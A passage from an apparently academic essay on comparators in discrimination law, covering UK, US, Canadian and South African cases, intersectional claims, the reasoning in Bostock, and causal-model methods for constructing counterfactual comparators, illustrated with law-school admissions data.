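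In *Denise Ondowa Boesi v Asda Stores Limited* (2023), Boesi objected that anyone in those circumstances would be disabled. The Employment Appeal Tribunal replied that this "need not necessarily be so", but gave no example. It is hard to think of one, because British law normally counts an impairment as a disability once it has substantially limited someone's everyday activities for a year.

The ruling in Boesi's case doesn't really depend on whether a suitable comparator exists. The employment tribunal had found that Asda dismissed her because of her long absence and her inability to do any available job. Following *Shamoon*, the appeal judge held that the comparator must share the circumstances that led to the decision. In *Omi*, by contrast, the Employment Appeal Tribunal accepted a comparator without the complainant's supposed inflexibility, because the shifts she wanted required little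 flexibility. Boesi's limitations were real and prevented her from working. But if the comparator always shares such limitations, a worker whose disability stops her doing the job will almost never win a direct discrimination claim.

### Black women between two comparisons

Intersectional discrimination is discrimination on several grounds that produces a distinct disadvantage, partly shared with people who have only some of the attributes. The term builds on Kimberlé Crenshaw's work of 1989. When a complaint involves two protected attributes, the tester must decide whether the comparator should differ in one or both. A Black woman could compare herself with a white woman, a Black man or a white man. Atrey counts seven possible comparator groups for a disabled Black woman in *Comparison in intersectional discrimination*. With n attributes of two values each, there are 2ⁿ − 1 comparator groups.

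Two invented hiring policies show why the choice matters. All the applicants are equally qualified.

| Applicant | Employer A refuses only Black women | Employer B hires only white men |
|---|---|---|
| White man | hired | hired |
| White woman | hired | refused |
| Black man | hired | refused |
| Black woman | refused | refused |

Employer B would treat the Black woman the same if only her race or only her sex were different. The employer holds both attributes against her, but only a comparison with a white man reveals the discrimination. If she has to prove race discrimination by comparison with a white woman and sex discrimination by comparison with a Black man, she loses both claims.

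At employer A, either change would have got her the job. Both comparisons should therefore help her, but a court can easily read them the wrong way round. It may reason that an employer who hires white women does not discriminate by sex, and that one who hires Black men does not discriminate by race. Overall hiring rates can mislead in the same way. If 100 women apply and five of them are Black, employer A still hires 95 percent of the women. (Statistical tests for such patterns raise problems of their own.)

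In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), Black women challenged a policy of laying off the most recently hired workers first. A federal court in Missouri said it would consider race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". It rejected the sex claim because General Motors had hired women, though Atrey explains that these women were white. It treated the race claim as identical to one that Black men had already brought. Atrey argues that the court could have drawn the opposite conclusions, because the better treatment of white women suggested race discrimination and the better treatment of Black men suggested sex discrimination.

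In *Bahl v Law Society* (2004), Kamlesh Bahl, a Black Asian woman and vice-president of the solicitors' professional body, alleged race and sex discrimination in its handling of staff complaints against her. The English Court of Appeal wanted separate evidence for each ground but used a single hypothetical comparator, a white male vice-president facing serious allegations of bullying. Atrey finds these demands incompatible and also objects that a comparison with a white man leaves out what Bahl's treatment might have in common with that of white women or Black men.

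Atrey adds that the court never worked out how the white man would have been treated, and went straight to the reasons for Bahl's treatment. This criticism is weaker, because *Shamoon* allows that approach. The demand for separate evidence was more harmful, since a stereotype about Black women may not affect how anyone else is treated. The Ninth Circuit recognised in *Lam v. University of Hawaii* (1994) that Asian women face stereotypes that neither Asian men nor white women face. The absence of discrimination against those two groups therefore could not disprove Lam's claim.

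Section 14 of the *Equality Act 2010* would have allowed claims of direct discrimination based on a combination of two protected attributes, but the government had not brought it into force when Atrey wrote. In the United States, according to Goldberg, most courts exclude as a comparator anyone who shares any of the attributes at issue. Even when a complainant finds a comparator, judges may suspect that the employer disliked something peculiar to her, because there are often so few people like her in a workplace.

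Atrey's preferred model is *Hassam v Jacobs* (2009), in which the South African Constitutional Court considered an inheritance law that excluded widows of polygynous Muslim marriages when the husband died without a will. The court compared these widows with several groups, including widows of monogamous Muslim marriages, widows of polygynous marriages under African customary law, and Muslim men. Together, the comparisons showed that the exclusion depended on religion, marital status and gender. No woman in such a marriage could have several husbands, so one possible comparator did not exist. The court treated this as further evidence of inequality between the sexes.

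Using every relevant comparison avoids an arbitrary choice. This was unusually easy in *Hassam* because a statute states how it treats each group, whereas a single refused promotion doesn't show how the employer treats most of the groups to be compared.

Even a full comparison by race and sex can miss discrimination within a group. Goldberg discusses an example by the legal scholars Devon Carbado and Mitu Gulati in which a firm promotes four Black women but not a fifth, whose work is just as good. The fifth woman dresses and socialises in ways that her employer associates more strongly with Black people. The four promotions seem to show that neither race nor sex mattered. To rebut that inference, she would need a comparator who is not Black but has the same style, and it is unclear what that would mean.

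### How an aid became a requirement

Goldberg argues that US courts have confused a way of detecting discrimination with discrimination itself. The comparator began as a shortcut for inferring a motive, but many judges now treat it as part of the definition of discrimination. In a 1999 dissent, Justice Thomas wrote that a finding of discrimination requires comparing similarly situated people in different groups. On this view, an employer who abuses everyone equally does not discriminate. A federal appeals court rejected a harassment claim in 2001 because the supervisor was "obnoxious to men and women alike".

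Goldberg regards a better-treated comparator as a by-product of discrimination. An employer can treat a woman badly because of her sex even if it treats no man nearby well. She relies on *County of Washington v. Gunther* (1981), in which female jail guards said that the county deliberately underpaid them because they were women. The county replied that there could be no discrimination unless the women did the same work as the male guards. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because a woman whose employer underpaid her on account of her sex would then have no remedy unless it also paid a man more for an equal job.

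This is a good argument against requiring a real comparator, but it does not make the hypothetical comparison unnecessary. Saying that the county underpaid the guards because they were women still implies that it would have paid them more had they been men.

Goldberg also thinks courts infer too much from comparators when they do exist. She imagines a manager who fires her from an ice-cream shop but keeps the men who work there. If his stated reasons are false, a court may infer that he fired her because of her sex, but he may have disliked her particular plans for college. The comparison rules out some explanations without proving that sex was the reason.

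The same courts can decide harassment and stereotyping cases without a comparator. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), an accounting firm refused to make Ann Hopkins a partner, and she was told to wear make-up and behave in a more feminine way. The Supreme Court acknowledged a finding that she had no comparators, but it let her rely on the remarks as evidence of why the firm had rejected her. In *Oncale v. Sundowner Offshore Services* (1998), men on an all-male oil rig had sexually assaulted and threatened a male colleague. The Court held unanimously that harassment in such a workplace could be sex discrimination. It still described the issue as whether one sex faced worse conditions than the other, but it listed direct comparison last among the ways to prove this. Judges could also consider the words and acts themselves and the relationships between the people involved.

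Goldberg suspects that judges prefer to use comparators in other cases because comparisons seem factual. A judge who finds that no colleague was similar enough has decided which differences matter, though she appears only to be reading the personnel files.

### Proof without a matching colleague

One remedy is expert evidence. An expert could explain why two employees are comparable despite having different supervisors, or how a stereotype affects decisions. According to Goldberg, research showing that people assume mothers are less competent and committed helped courts accept parents' claims without comparators. But research on employers in general cannot establish what a particular manager was thinking.

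Goldberg also considers hypothetical comparators, which European law already allows, but fears that they would make American judges uneasy. If the only African American senior executive at a bank brings a claim, a court that simply imagines a white executive has little evidence that the treatment was discriminatory rather than bad but lawful. *Parmar* suggests a partial answer, since the tribunal there based its imagined manager on how the director had dealt with real ones, but the bank executive may have no comparable colleagues.

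Goldberg would prefer to extend the approach of the harassment cases to all claims. Courts would treat comparators as one kind of evidence among others, alongside remarks by managers and colleagues, the make-up of the workforce, and patterns such as repeated exclusion from important events. At present, courts that focus on comparators often dismiss hostile comments as "stray remarks". Goldberg accepts that more cases would go to trial and that employers would pay more to settle. She answers the objection that judges would interfere too much in business by saying that the complainant would still have to prove the reason for the treatment.

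### Does "unfavourable" remove the comparison?

Some legislatures have removed the comparison from the test for some claims. Sections 15 and 18 of the *Equality Act 2010* refer to treating someone "unfavourably", rather than "less favourably" than others, as in section 13.

Section 18 protects women against unfavourable treatment because of pregnancy or an illness resulting from it. A woman whose employer dismisses her for such an illness no longer has to show that a sick man would have kept his job. Section 15 forbids unfavourable treatment because of something that arises from a disability, unless the treatment is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. According to Parklane Plowden's *Section 15 Equality Act 2010* (2018), the section was meant to remove the comparison with a non-disabled person that the House of Lords had required in *Malcolm v Lewisham* (2008). The judge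 in *Boesi* thought the case showed why section 15 was needed. Under that section, the argument would have been about whether Asda could justify the dismissal, with no need to imagine a non-disabled worker who could not stand for ten minutes.

Australia has similar tests. The Australian Capital Territory has used "unfavourably" since 1991, and the state of Victoria adopted the word in 2010. Campbell and Smith ask whether this wording removes the need for a comparator. On the most common reading, treatment is unfavourable if it sets back a person's interests. A woman who loses her job has lost income, whatever happened to her colleagues, so she needs no comparator to show that her treatment was unfavourable. But Campbell and Smith argue that this reading covers far too much. As one tribunal member complained, a disabled person could claim unfavourable treatment merely because he did not get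 what he wanted.

The UK Supreme Court faced this problem in *Williams v The Trustees of Swansea University Pension & Assurance Scheme* (2018). Thompsons' *equally unfavourable* sets out the facts. Mr Williams retired at 38 because of his disabilities and received an immediate pension, calculated as though he had worked until retirement age. But the scheme based it on his part-time salary, and he had gone part-time because of his disabilities. He argued that the scheme should have used his earlier full-time salary. The court found nothing unfavourable in the award. As Mondaq's *basing an ill health early retirement pension on part time salary* explains, the court regarded the pension as an advantage that a person without a disability could not have had.

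Deciding whether treatment is "unfavourable" still involves a comparison. Williams did well compared with a non-disabled colleague of 38, who would have received no pension, but badly compared with someone whose disability had struck suddenly while he was working full-time. The Court of Appeal had considered the second comparison and held that missing out on a greater advantage was not unfavourable treatment. The baseline for a dismissal is too obvious to need stating, but for a benefit someone has to choose a baseline, and the word "unfavourable" does not specify which one.

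The tribunal member who worried about disabled people's disappointed wishes proposed using the treatment the complainant could reasonably have expected as the baseline, instead of another person's treatment. Campbell and Smith note that this is still a comparison, but between two ways of treating the same person. They conclude that whether a comparator is needed depends on why discrimination is wrong. If the law protects an interest that each person has independently of others, a comparator may be unnecessary. If discrimination is wrong because it treats people unequally, judges will need a comparator to decide what counts as unfavourable.

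A tribunal applying section 18 no longer compares a pregnant woman with a sick man, but deciding whether an employer acted "because of" her pregnancy can still involve a comparison. If the employer says it dismissed her for theft, the tribunal must still decide whether her pregnancy was a reason. One natural test is whether the employer would have dismissed her for the same conduct had she not been pregnant.

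In *Withler v Canada* (2011), the Supreme Court of Canada kept comparison as part of the test but held that a complainant need not identify a group that matches hers in everything except the protected attribute. The court hoped this would help people with intersectional claims. Atrey doubts that flexibility is enough, because courts still need some principle for choosing comparisons. Her example is *Falkiner* (2002), a case about a rule that cut off single people's welfare benefits as soon as they began living with a partner. The Ontario court took a flexible approach but still constructed separate comparators for sex, marital status and receipt of welfare, without properly explaining its choices.

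Atrey thinks the statistics in *Falkiner* were perhaps all the court needed. Women made up 60 percent of single people on benefits but nearly 90 percent of those who lost them under the rule. If those who lost benefits came from this group, single women were between five and six times as likely as single men to lose theirs. This is still a comparison between women and men, but it does not require a carefully matched man.

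### The case for keeping comparators

Some philosophers would find this unsurprising. Campbell and Smith cite John Gardner, who holds that discrimination is a form of injustice and that comparisons between people are essential to the duty not to discriminate. Comparison also has a practical defence. A manager who is rude to a Black employee may be rude to everyone, and the quickest way to find out is to look at how he treats the others. Without that check, a tribunal could mistake general rudeness for discrimination. Goldberg herself counts comparators among the best resources when an employer denies a discriminatory motive.

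These reasons support using comparators, but they don't justify rejecting every claim that lacks one. In *Are discrimination comparators outdated?* (2021), the British employment lawyers Hemsi and Mayberry propose keeping both real and hypothetical comparators but no longer requiring them. They overstate the present rule when they write that a claim fails if no comparator can be identified, since *Shamoon* already lets a tribunal begin with the reason for the treatment. Their proposal would change the law much more in the Fifth Circuit than in the UK.

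## What to hold fixed when the protected attribute is changed

Even a court that no longer insists on a comparator may ask whether the decision would have been the same had the complainant belonged to the other group. To answer, it must imagine changing her race or sex while keeping her other traits. The Seventh Circuit's wording in *Carson* keeps everything else the same, but this is often impossible because traits depend on one another. Clara has 12 papers and would supposedly have 18 if she had not become a mother. A man with her talent and drive would therefore have 18 papers, while a man with 12 must have had less talent, less drive or some misfortune of his own. Anyone who imagines Clara as a man has to choose between keeping her talent and drive and keeping her number of papers.

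### Why "had she been a man" is incomplete

Philosophers often analyse counterfactuals using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. On the account that Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed in the late 1960s and early 1970s, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true if, among the worlds where A happens, B happens in those most similar to ours. Stalnaker assumed that one world is always the most similar, whereas Lewis allowed ties. To apply either version, we have to decide what makes one world more similar to ours than another.

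Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann (2022), in *Supreme Confusion About Causality at the Supreme Court*, ask whether a glass that shattered when you dropped it would have shattered if you had not dropped it. It would not have if you had kept hold of it, but it would have if you had thrown it at the wall. In a kitchen, everyone knows which alternative you mean. Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann argue that judges have no such shared understanding of what a complainant would have been like with a different sex.

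*Ceteris paribus logic in counterfactual reasoning* (Girard and Triplett, 2016) discusses an example by the philosopher Kit Fine that led Lewis to say more about similarity. Suppose President Nixon had a button that launched a nuclear missile at the Soviet Union. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. But a world in which a tiny fault stops the missile looks much more like ours than a world in ruins does. Lewis replied that it matters most to avoid large violations of the laws of nature, then to match actual history exactly for as long as possible, and then to avoid small violations. Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing, so looking like ours afterwards gives the world with the fault no great advantage.

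This ranking is not much use in Clara's case, because a tribunal has neither of the two resulting scenarios in mind. In the first, a small change at conception makes her a boy, but his life would then have gone differently, and he might have become a dentist. In the second, her actual career is preserved up to the tenure meeting, but she would have to turn into a man overnight without anyone noticing, which is a large violation of the laws of nature.

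Girard and Triplett propose that a counterfactual should state what must stay fixed. They write [φ, Γ]ψ for "if φ were the case, and every statement in Γ kept its current truth value, ψ would be the case". Let φ be "Clara is a man" and ψ be "the university gives Clara tenure". The counterfactual is false if Γ contains "Clara has 12 papers", but true if Γ contains statements about her talent and drive and leaves the number of papers free to change.

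Adding statements to Γ does not always improve the comparison. In the Nixon example, if we hold fixed both that no fault occurs and that no missile launches, there is no world left in which Nixon presses the button. The counterfactual is then true only because no world contradicts it. The search for a man who matches a pregnant woman in every respect except sex fails for the same reason.

### *Bostock* and the two women

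In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the justices of the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed about what to hold fixed. Gerald Bostock worked in child welfare for the county, which fired him soon after he joined a gay softball league. The Court heard his case together with those of a gay skydiving instructor and a transgender woman who worked at a funeral home. For the purposes of the appeal, the employers did not dispute that they had fired all three for being gay or transgender. The Court had to decide whether this counted as firing them "because of" sex, which Title VII forbids.

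In Bostock v. Clayton County, six justices of the US Supreme Court held that firing someone for being gay is sex discrimination. Justice Gorsuch, who wrote for them, applied the but-for test, under which judges "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". He imagined a man and a woman who are both attracted to men and are otherwise identical in their employer's eyes. If the employer fires only the man, he loses his job for something the employer tolerates in a woman. In another example, an employer fires anyone known to be gay, and a model employee brings a wife to the office party. The employee will be fired if she is a woman but not if he is a man.

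The three dissenters objected to this choice of comparator. As OnLabor's *Opinion Summary Bostock v. Clayton County* reports, Justice Alito pointed out that the man and the woman who are attracted to men differ in sexual orientation as well as sex. On this view, changing only Bostock's sex means comparing him with a woman who is attracted to women, and the county would presumably have fired her too.

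The employer's policy, as it applies to people attracted to one sex, looks like this:

| | Attracted to men | Attracted to women |
|---|---|---|
| Man | fired | kept |
| Woman | kept | fired |

Gorsuch compares the man in the first column with the woman in the same column, while Alito compares him with the woman in the other column. Both can claim to have changed only one thing, because the comparison involves three facts, and any two of them determine the third. These are the employee's sex, the sex of the people the employee is attracted to, and whether the two are the same. If Bostock's sex changes, either the sex he is attracted to or his orientation also has to change, and a judge can't determine which from the instruction to change one thing at a time.

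Gorsuch argues that an employer who fires both gay men and lesbians still violates Title VII, because the statute protects individuals rather than groups. An employer who fires Hannah for being insufficiently feminine and Bob for being insufficiently masculine has broken the law twice, even though it has treated men and women equally as groups. By the same reasoning, firing a woman for being attracted to women is a second violation and doesn't excuse firing Bostock. But this assumes that firing her was sex discrimination, which the dissenters deny.

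An older case, *Phillips v. Martin Marietta Corp.* (1971), gives the majority better support. The company allegedly refused to hire women with young children but hired men with children of the same age. A rejected applicant might have told her friends that the company did not want mothers. The Court still treated this as sex discrimination, even though the company generally favoured women. "Mother" combines a person's sex with the fact of having children, much as "gay" combines a person's sex with that of their partners. If judges can separate the two parts of "mother" and compare a mother with a father, it is not obvious why they should treat "gay" as a single trait.

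Still, the cases are not quite parallel. An employer who rejected every parent of young children would treat mothers and fathers alike, and a mother would have no grounds for complaint under *Phillips*. An employer who rejects every gay applicant also applies the same rule to men and women, so Gorsuch has to show that classifying applicants as gay itself relies on sex. The employers suggested a test in which applicants would tick a box if they were gay, and someone would remove every clue to their sex before the employer saw the form. Gorsuch replied that an employer who rejected everyone who ticked a box marked "black or Catholic" would still be discriminating, even without knowing which applied to whom. Alito answered that anyone rejected for ticking that box is rejected for being Black or Catholic, whereas an employer who rejects applicants for ticking the box for gay applicants need not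 consider sex, even if the applicants had to consider their own sex to fill it in.

The dissenters also appealed to ordinary language, since someone fired for being gay would hardly say sex was the reason. Gorsuch replied that in conversation people mention the most informative cause, while the but-for test covers every cause without which the dismissal would not have happened. His reply explains why people talk as they do, but it does not settle which woman to compare Bostock with.

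### A test that needs a theory first

Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann think the but-for test cannot settle which comparator to use. In their view, the *Bostock* majority reached its result by dividing "being gay" into an employee's own sex and the sex of his partners, and changing only the employee's own sex. The employers and the Trump administration had proposed a lesbian as the comparator, while Bostock's side had proposed a straight woman. To choose between them, a judge needs a prior view of how employers ought to treat people, given what sex means in our society. Even *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, which defends causal tests of discrimination, accepts that the choice of contrast requires a normative judgment.

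The but-for test comes from tort law, which deals with compensation for injuries. Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann explain that in tort law, a doctrine of duty narrows the alternatives a court considers. After a road accident, for example, a court asks what would have happened if the driver had taken proper care, not if the driver had stayed at home. Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann want discrimination cases to follow the same order. A court would first decide whether a policy was discriminatory, for instance because it was based on a demeaning stereotype or reinforced the subordination of women, and only then ask whether the complainant would have kept her job without that policy.

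*Shamoon* already allows British tribunals to investigate the reason for the treatment before they choose a comparator. Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann go further by requiring the judge to decide what makes a reason wrongful, and they acknowledge that they have not provided a full theory of that. Judges may disagree about the social meaning of a policy at least as much as about comparators. The ambiguity also does less harm in easier cases. For example, the Black worker at the 60th percentile in *Carson* has a good claim whether or not anyone adjusts the ranking for past disadvantage.

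In *Dimensional Disparate Treatment*, the law professor Benjamin Eidelson agrees that the majority's test is empty without criteria for what to hold constant, but he defends the result. He argues that a decision is "because of" a person's sex if it rests on any fact about what that person is like with respect to sex, including how that person's sex relates to someone else's. Bostock would have kept his job if his sex had been different from that of the people he was attracted to. Eidelson thinks this is enough, so there is no need to choose between the two women. His account also covers Jonker's basketball coach, since the employer relies on a relation between the coach's race and his wife's. But it works only if the statute's words cover such relations, which a dissenter can also dispute.

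### The two comparators defined

Alvarez and Ruggieri have names for the two kinds of comparator that Mike and Vincent represent. A ceteris paribus comparator ("all else being equal") matches the complainant's actual traits. This is the usual rule, d(x, x′) ≤ ε, in which the distance takes no account of group membership. A mutatis mutandis comparator ("with the necessary changes made") also comes from the other group, but matches the traits she would have had without the effects of the protected attribute. It satisfies

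d̃((x, a), (x′, a′)) ≤ ε,

where d̃ is a group-aware distance, meaning that it depends on the protected attributes as well as the other traits. One way to construct it is to find a function g that adjusts the complainant's traits, and then to measure the ordinary distance from the result:

d̃((x, a), (x′, a′)) = d(g(x, a), x′).

Clara has 12 papers, so x is 12, and g(x, a) is 18. Let d be the difference in the number of papers and let ε be zero. The ordinary distance from Clara is 0 to Mike and 6 to Vincent, so only Mike qualifies as a comparator. The group-aware distance reverses these values, so only Vincent qualifies.

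The two kinds of comparator are the same if the protected attribute has no effect on the traits in x, because g then leaves x unchanged. Alvarez and Ruggieri suggest that orchestra auditions behind a screen may come close to this case, on the assumption that sex does not affect how well someone plays. Even if the comparators differ, they may lead to the same verdict. For example, if the university gave tenure for ten papers, Clara, Mike and Vincent would all have it.

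The figure of 18 is the number of papers Clara would have if she were not a mother, but a male Clara might still have had children. Suppose that fathers publish two fewer papers than they would have without children. If the tester keeps parenthood fixed, as the Court did in *Phillips*, the comparator is a father with 16 papers. For Vincent to remain the comparator, the tester has to remove the whole effect of having children on publications, including the part that fathers also experience. A tester who uses a mutatis mutandis comparator must therefore also specify what stays fixed.

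### Is "treat like cases alike" empty?

If Westen's charge of circularity is right, the principle of equal treatment cannot decide between Mike and Vincent, because someone must first say which likenesses matter. In *The Empty Idea of Equality*, he went further and argued that once we have a rule, the idea of equality adds nothing to it. If the rule is that 15 papers earn tenure, for example, the university can apply it to Clara and Mike separately, without comparing them.

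One reply is that some complaints make sense only as comparisons with how others are treated. Discrimination law allows a university to require 10 papers for tenure, or 20, but not 12 from men and 18 from women. Under that policy, a woman with 15 papers has a complaint. If the university raised the men's threshold to 18, she would have no complaint, although she would be no better off.

Westen could answer that "ignore sex" is just another rule about which likenesses matter. Even if the reply survives this objection, it does not help Clara. A university that ignores sex when it counts papers must still decide whether to count the papers that being a mother kept her from writing. Westen is right that the principle of equality presupposes an answer to that question. Alvarez and Ruggieri accept the circularity and conclude that no tool for testing discrimination is neutral. They still prefer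 a formal distance to arguing about each pair of people separately, because a test may need many comparators.

### Abduction, action and prediction

To find a mutatis mutandis comparator, the tester needs some way of calculating g. Alvarez and Ruggieri use a structural causal model, a set of equations stating how each variable results from others. Each equation also contains a term U for whatever influences the variable but does not appear in the model. The calculation has three steps:

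1. Abduction: infer the complainant's own U terms from her actual traits.
2. Action: set the protected attribute to the value for the other group.
3. Prediction: recalculate the other traits from the equations, using the new attribute and the complainant's own U terms.

Abduction is what ties the result to a particular person. Without it, the equations would describe only an average member of the other group.

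Alvarez and Ruggieri apply this to a survey of 21,790 American law students. The model comes from *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), by Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, who used it to predict students' success at law school. It has one equation for undergraduate grades, on a scale up to 4, and one for the law school admission test, on a scale up to 48. With the coefficients that Alvarez and Ruggieri estimated by linear regression, the equations are

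grades = 3.21 − 0.22R + 0.13G + U₁

test = 37.8 − 4.64R − 0.61G + U₂.

R is 1 for a non-white applicant and 0 for a white one, and G is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The coefficients for race are larger in size than those for gender, especially on the test. *Privilege Scores* (2025), which analyses data from the same survey, found no relevant effects of gender.

The admission rule is invented. It adds 0.6 times an applicant's grades to 0.4 times the test score and admits anyone whose total is above 20.8. Alvarez and Ruggieri derived this cut-off from the median entry requirements at Yale, which are grades of 3.93 and a test score of 46.1. The test dominates the total despite its smaller weight, because it can contribute up to 19.2 points and grades only up to 2.4.

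Consider a non-white man with grades of 3.7 and a test score of 43. His admission score is 0.6 × 3.7 + 0.4 × 43 = 19.42, so the school refuses him. To construct his mutatis mutandis comparator:

1. Abduction: the equations predict grades of 2.99 and a test score of 33.16 for an average non-white man. His own terms are the differences, U₁ = 0.71 and U₂ = 9.84.
2. Action: change R from 1 to 0.
3. Prediction: his grades become 3.21 + 0.71 = 3.92, and his test score becomes 37.8 + 9.84 = 47.64.

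| | Grades | Test | Admission score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 3.70 | 43.00 | 19.42 | refused |
| Ceteris paribus comparator | 3.70 | 43.00 | 19.42 | refused |
| Mutatis mutandis comparator | 3.92 | 47.64 | 21.41 | admitted |

Comparing the complainant with someone identical except for the protected attribute can never reveal a problem with the school's rule. The school considers only grades and test scores, which are the same for both people, so both get the same decision.

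Adjusting a profile doesn't always improve it. A white woman with the same results would, as a man, have lower grades (3.57) and a slightly higher test score (43.61). The resulting admission score of 19.59 is still too low. If the school considered only grades, she would be compared with a man whose grades were worse than hers, which would weaken her claim.

### A lower cut-off by another name

These equations have a consequence that is an inference from the fitted model, not a finding that Alvarez and Ruggieri report. Changing R from 1 to 0 adds 0.22 to every non-white applicant's grades and 4.64 to the test score, whatever that person's U terms are. The admission score therefore always rises by

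0.6 × 0.22 + 0.4 × 4.64 = 1.988.

In this additive model, comparing each non-white applicant with an adjusted self has the same effect as lowering the group's cut-off by about 1.99 points, because an adjusted score exceeds 20.8 exactly when the actual score exceeds 18.812. All applicants between the two cut-offs have a comparator whom the school would admit, and those below 18.812 do not.

The calculation adds the same 4.64 points to the test score of everyone in the group, whether they are a surgeon's son from an expensive school or someone whose school had no library. Abduction preserves what is individual about each person, but the effect of race in the equations is an average. Holland's problem therefore remains, because an average effect may be a poor guide to what would have happened to any one person. The model also gives impossible results near the top of the scale, where it would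 raise a test score of 44 to 48.64, which is more than the maximum.

Another model can adjust each person's attributes by a different amount. In *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023), an earlier paper by Alvarez and Ruggieri, a simulated bank considers an applicant's annual salary and account balance. Being a woman lowers both, by amounts that vary from woman to woman, and a lower salary reduces the balance further. One woman has a salary of $35,000 and a balance of $7,948. As a man, she would have $50,796 and $13,852. The bank lends only if the salary plus five times the balance exceeds $225,000. Her total rises from $74,740 to $120,056, so the bank would refuse her either way. The researchers know how large the penalties are because they wrote the simulation's equations, but anyone applying the method to real applicants would have to estimate them.

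The law-school estimates rest on strong assumptions too. The coefficient of −4.64 is the gap in average test scores between non-white and white people of the same gender. To treat the whole gap as an effect of race, one must assume that no outside factor affects both a person's race and their test score. It is also disputed whether race can be varied on its own. Finally, the survey covered only people already at law school, and the gap among all applicants may have been larger or smaller.

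### Disadvantage that arose elsewhere

Even if the estimates are right, the law school can object that it did not cause the gap in test scores. It can argue that it applied the same rule to everybody and should not be held responsible if unequal schools or family wealth put some applicants at a disadvantage.

This is a good defence against a claim of direct discrimination. The school refused the man with 19.42 points because of his score and would have refused a white man with the same score. Under *Shamoon*, the comparator must share the circumstances that led to the decision. Here that circumstance is the score, which the comparator with 21.41 points does not share.

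*Privilege Scores* imagines how an applicant might respond. Bell, a woman of colour, is rejected because a model predicts that her chance of finishing law school is too low. She argues that in a world without racism and sexism she would have had better schools, fewer money worries and a higher test score. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* makes a similar point about effort. If a woman has to work harder than a man to achieve the same record, it is unfair to compare the two without adjusting for the extra work. These arguments give good reason to think that the applicant has suffered an injustice, but they do not yet explain why this particular school should make up for it.

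Wachter and colleagues, whose work Alvarez and Ruggieri draw on, offer a reason based on the purpose of the law. They argue that European non-discrimination law aims at substantive equality, which requires changing unequal conditions as well as applying the same rules to everyone. They call a method "bias preserving" if it treats society as it is as neutral, and "bias transforming" if it does not. On this view, Mike belongs to the existing world, and Vincent represents what the law should aim for. Alvarez and Ruggieri note that US law does not seem to share this aim. Even in Europe, a goal for society as a whole does not determine how much of it each employer or school must achieve in a single decision.

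The law on indirect discrimination provides a firmer reply. The police force with the height requirement did not make women shorter than men, but it must still justify the requirement because the rule turns that difference into a disadvantage in getting a job. The law school is in a similar position. It chose to weight the test so heavily, and the fact that it did not create the gap does not show that it needed to do so.

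The school may still have a good answer if the test measures skills that students need from the first week. An applicant who scored 43 then lacks some of what an applicant with 47.64 has, however unfair the reason. If the test instead understates what non-white applicants can do, the adjustment corrects a faulty measurement, and the school loses nothing by it. The evidence from *Counterfactual Fairness* is ambiguous. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues found that predictions of first-year grades became somewhat less accurate once they removed the influence of race and sex, which suggests that the part of the scores linked to race and sex helps to predict performance. But their model allows race to affect first-year grades as well, so the scores may predict grades partly because the same disadvantages continue.

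Applicants with a justified complaint about the rule would not each be entitled to the decision that the adjusted comparator would have received. The usual remedy for an unjustified height requirement is to change it for everyone, not to add a few centimetres to each woman's height. If the school did use a cut-off of 18.81 for non-white applicants, a white applicant with 19.42 points could use as a ceteris paribus comparator a non-white applicant who was admitted with the same score. The claim would be one of direct discrimination, which a defendant in principle cannot justify under EU law. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) notes that the US Supreme Court has overturned affirmative action. The adjusted comparator is therefore more useful for showing that a neutral rule needs a justification than for deciding whom to admit.

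It would be easier for Clara's university to disregard the time that academics of either sex spend caring for young children, and judge their publications over the remaining years. This would also help Mike if he had stayed at home with his children. It might correct much of the disadvantage in Clara's record without anyone having to work out how many papers she would have written as a man.

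## Can race or sex be changed while the rest of the person stays the same?

To construct an adjusted comparator for the law-school applicant, Alvarez and Ruggieri changed R from 1 to 0 and recalculated his grades and test score. Their equations assume that race can be changed without changing anything that race does not affect. Many statisticians, sociologists and philosophers doubt that this is possible. If they are right, it is unclear what it means for a comparator to differ from the complainant only in race.

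Holland raised an early version of this doubt in 1986, when he denied that a pupil's race could cause a test score. He wrote that for the pupil's race to change, the pupil would have to change and "no longer be the same unit". On this view, someone who says that race caused a low test score can only mean that race and scores are associated in a population. Holland and the statistician Donald Rubin summarized the general idea as "no causation without manipulation".

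The economist James Heckman replied that Holland had mistaken a practical problem for a theoretical one, because we can define the effect of race even if we cannot measure it. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, thinks that practical limits and personal identity both matter little. No ethics board would let researchers force people to smoke, for example, but we know what that experiment would look like. The important question is whether race can vary independently of a person's other properties. If changing someone's race meant changing everything else about them, we could not tell whether race caused a decision or was only evidence of what did.

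A change of race may be possible and still be the wrong one for testing discrimination. Weinberger discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Alexandre Marcellesi in which scientists alter a fetus's genes to give the future child a different race. Even if this made sense, it would not show whether an employer discriminated last week, for the same reason that changing Clara's sex at conception would not settle her tenure case.

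### The modularity problem

In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman, Eberhardt and Icard address a more general difficulty, known as the modularity problem. It takes the form of an argument:

1. A person suffers direct racial discrimination only if her race causes her worse treatment.
2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if it is modular, meaning that one can intervene on race alone and trace the resulting effects to it.
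3. Race is a social construct, bound up with features such as schooling, neighbourhood and names, so one cannot intervene on it alone.
4. Therefore, causal models cannot represent racial discrimination.

The second premise does not require everything else to stay the same. If race affects test scores, an intervention on race may change the scores, as it did for the law-school applicant. The difficulty arises when a feature is part of race rather than an effect of it. Total cholesterol, for example, is roughly the sum of "good" and "bad" cholesterol. The total can't rise unless at least one of them does, and the effect on the heart depends on which one rises. According to the third premise, race is related to some social features as total cholesterol is to its parts. The same argument applies to sex if being a woman consists partly in how a society expects women to dress, speak and behave.

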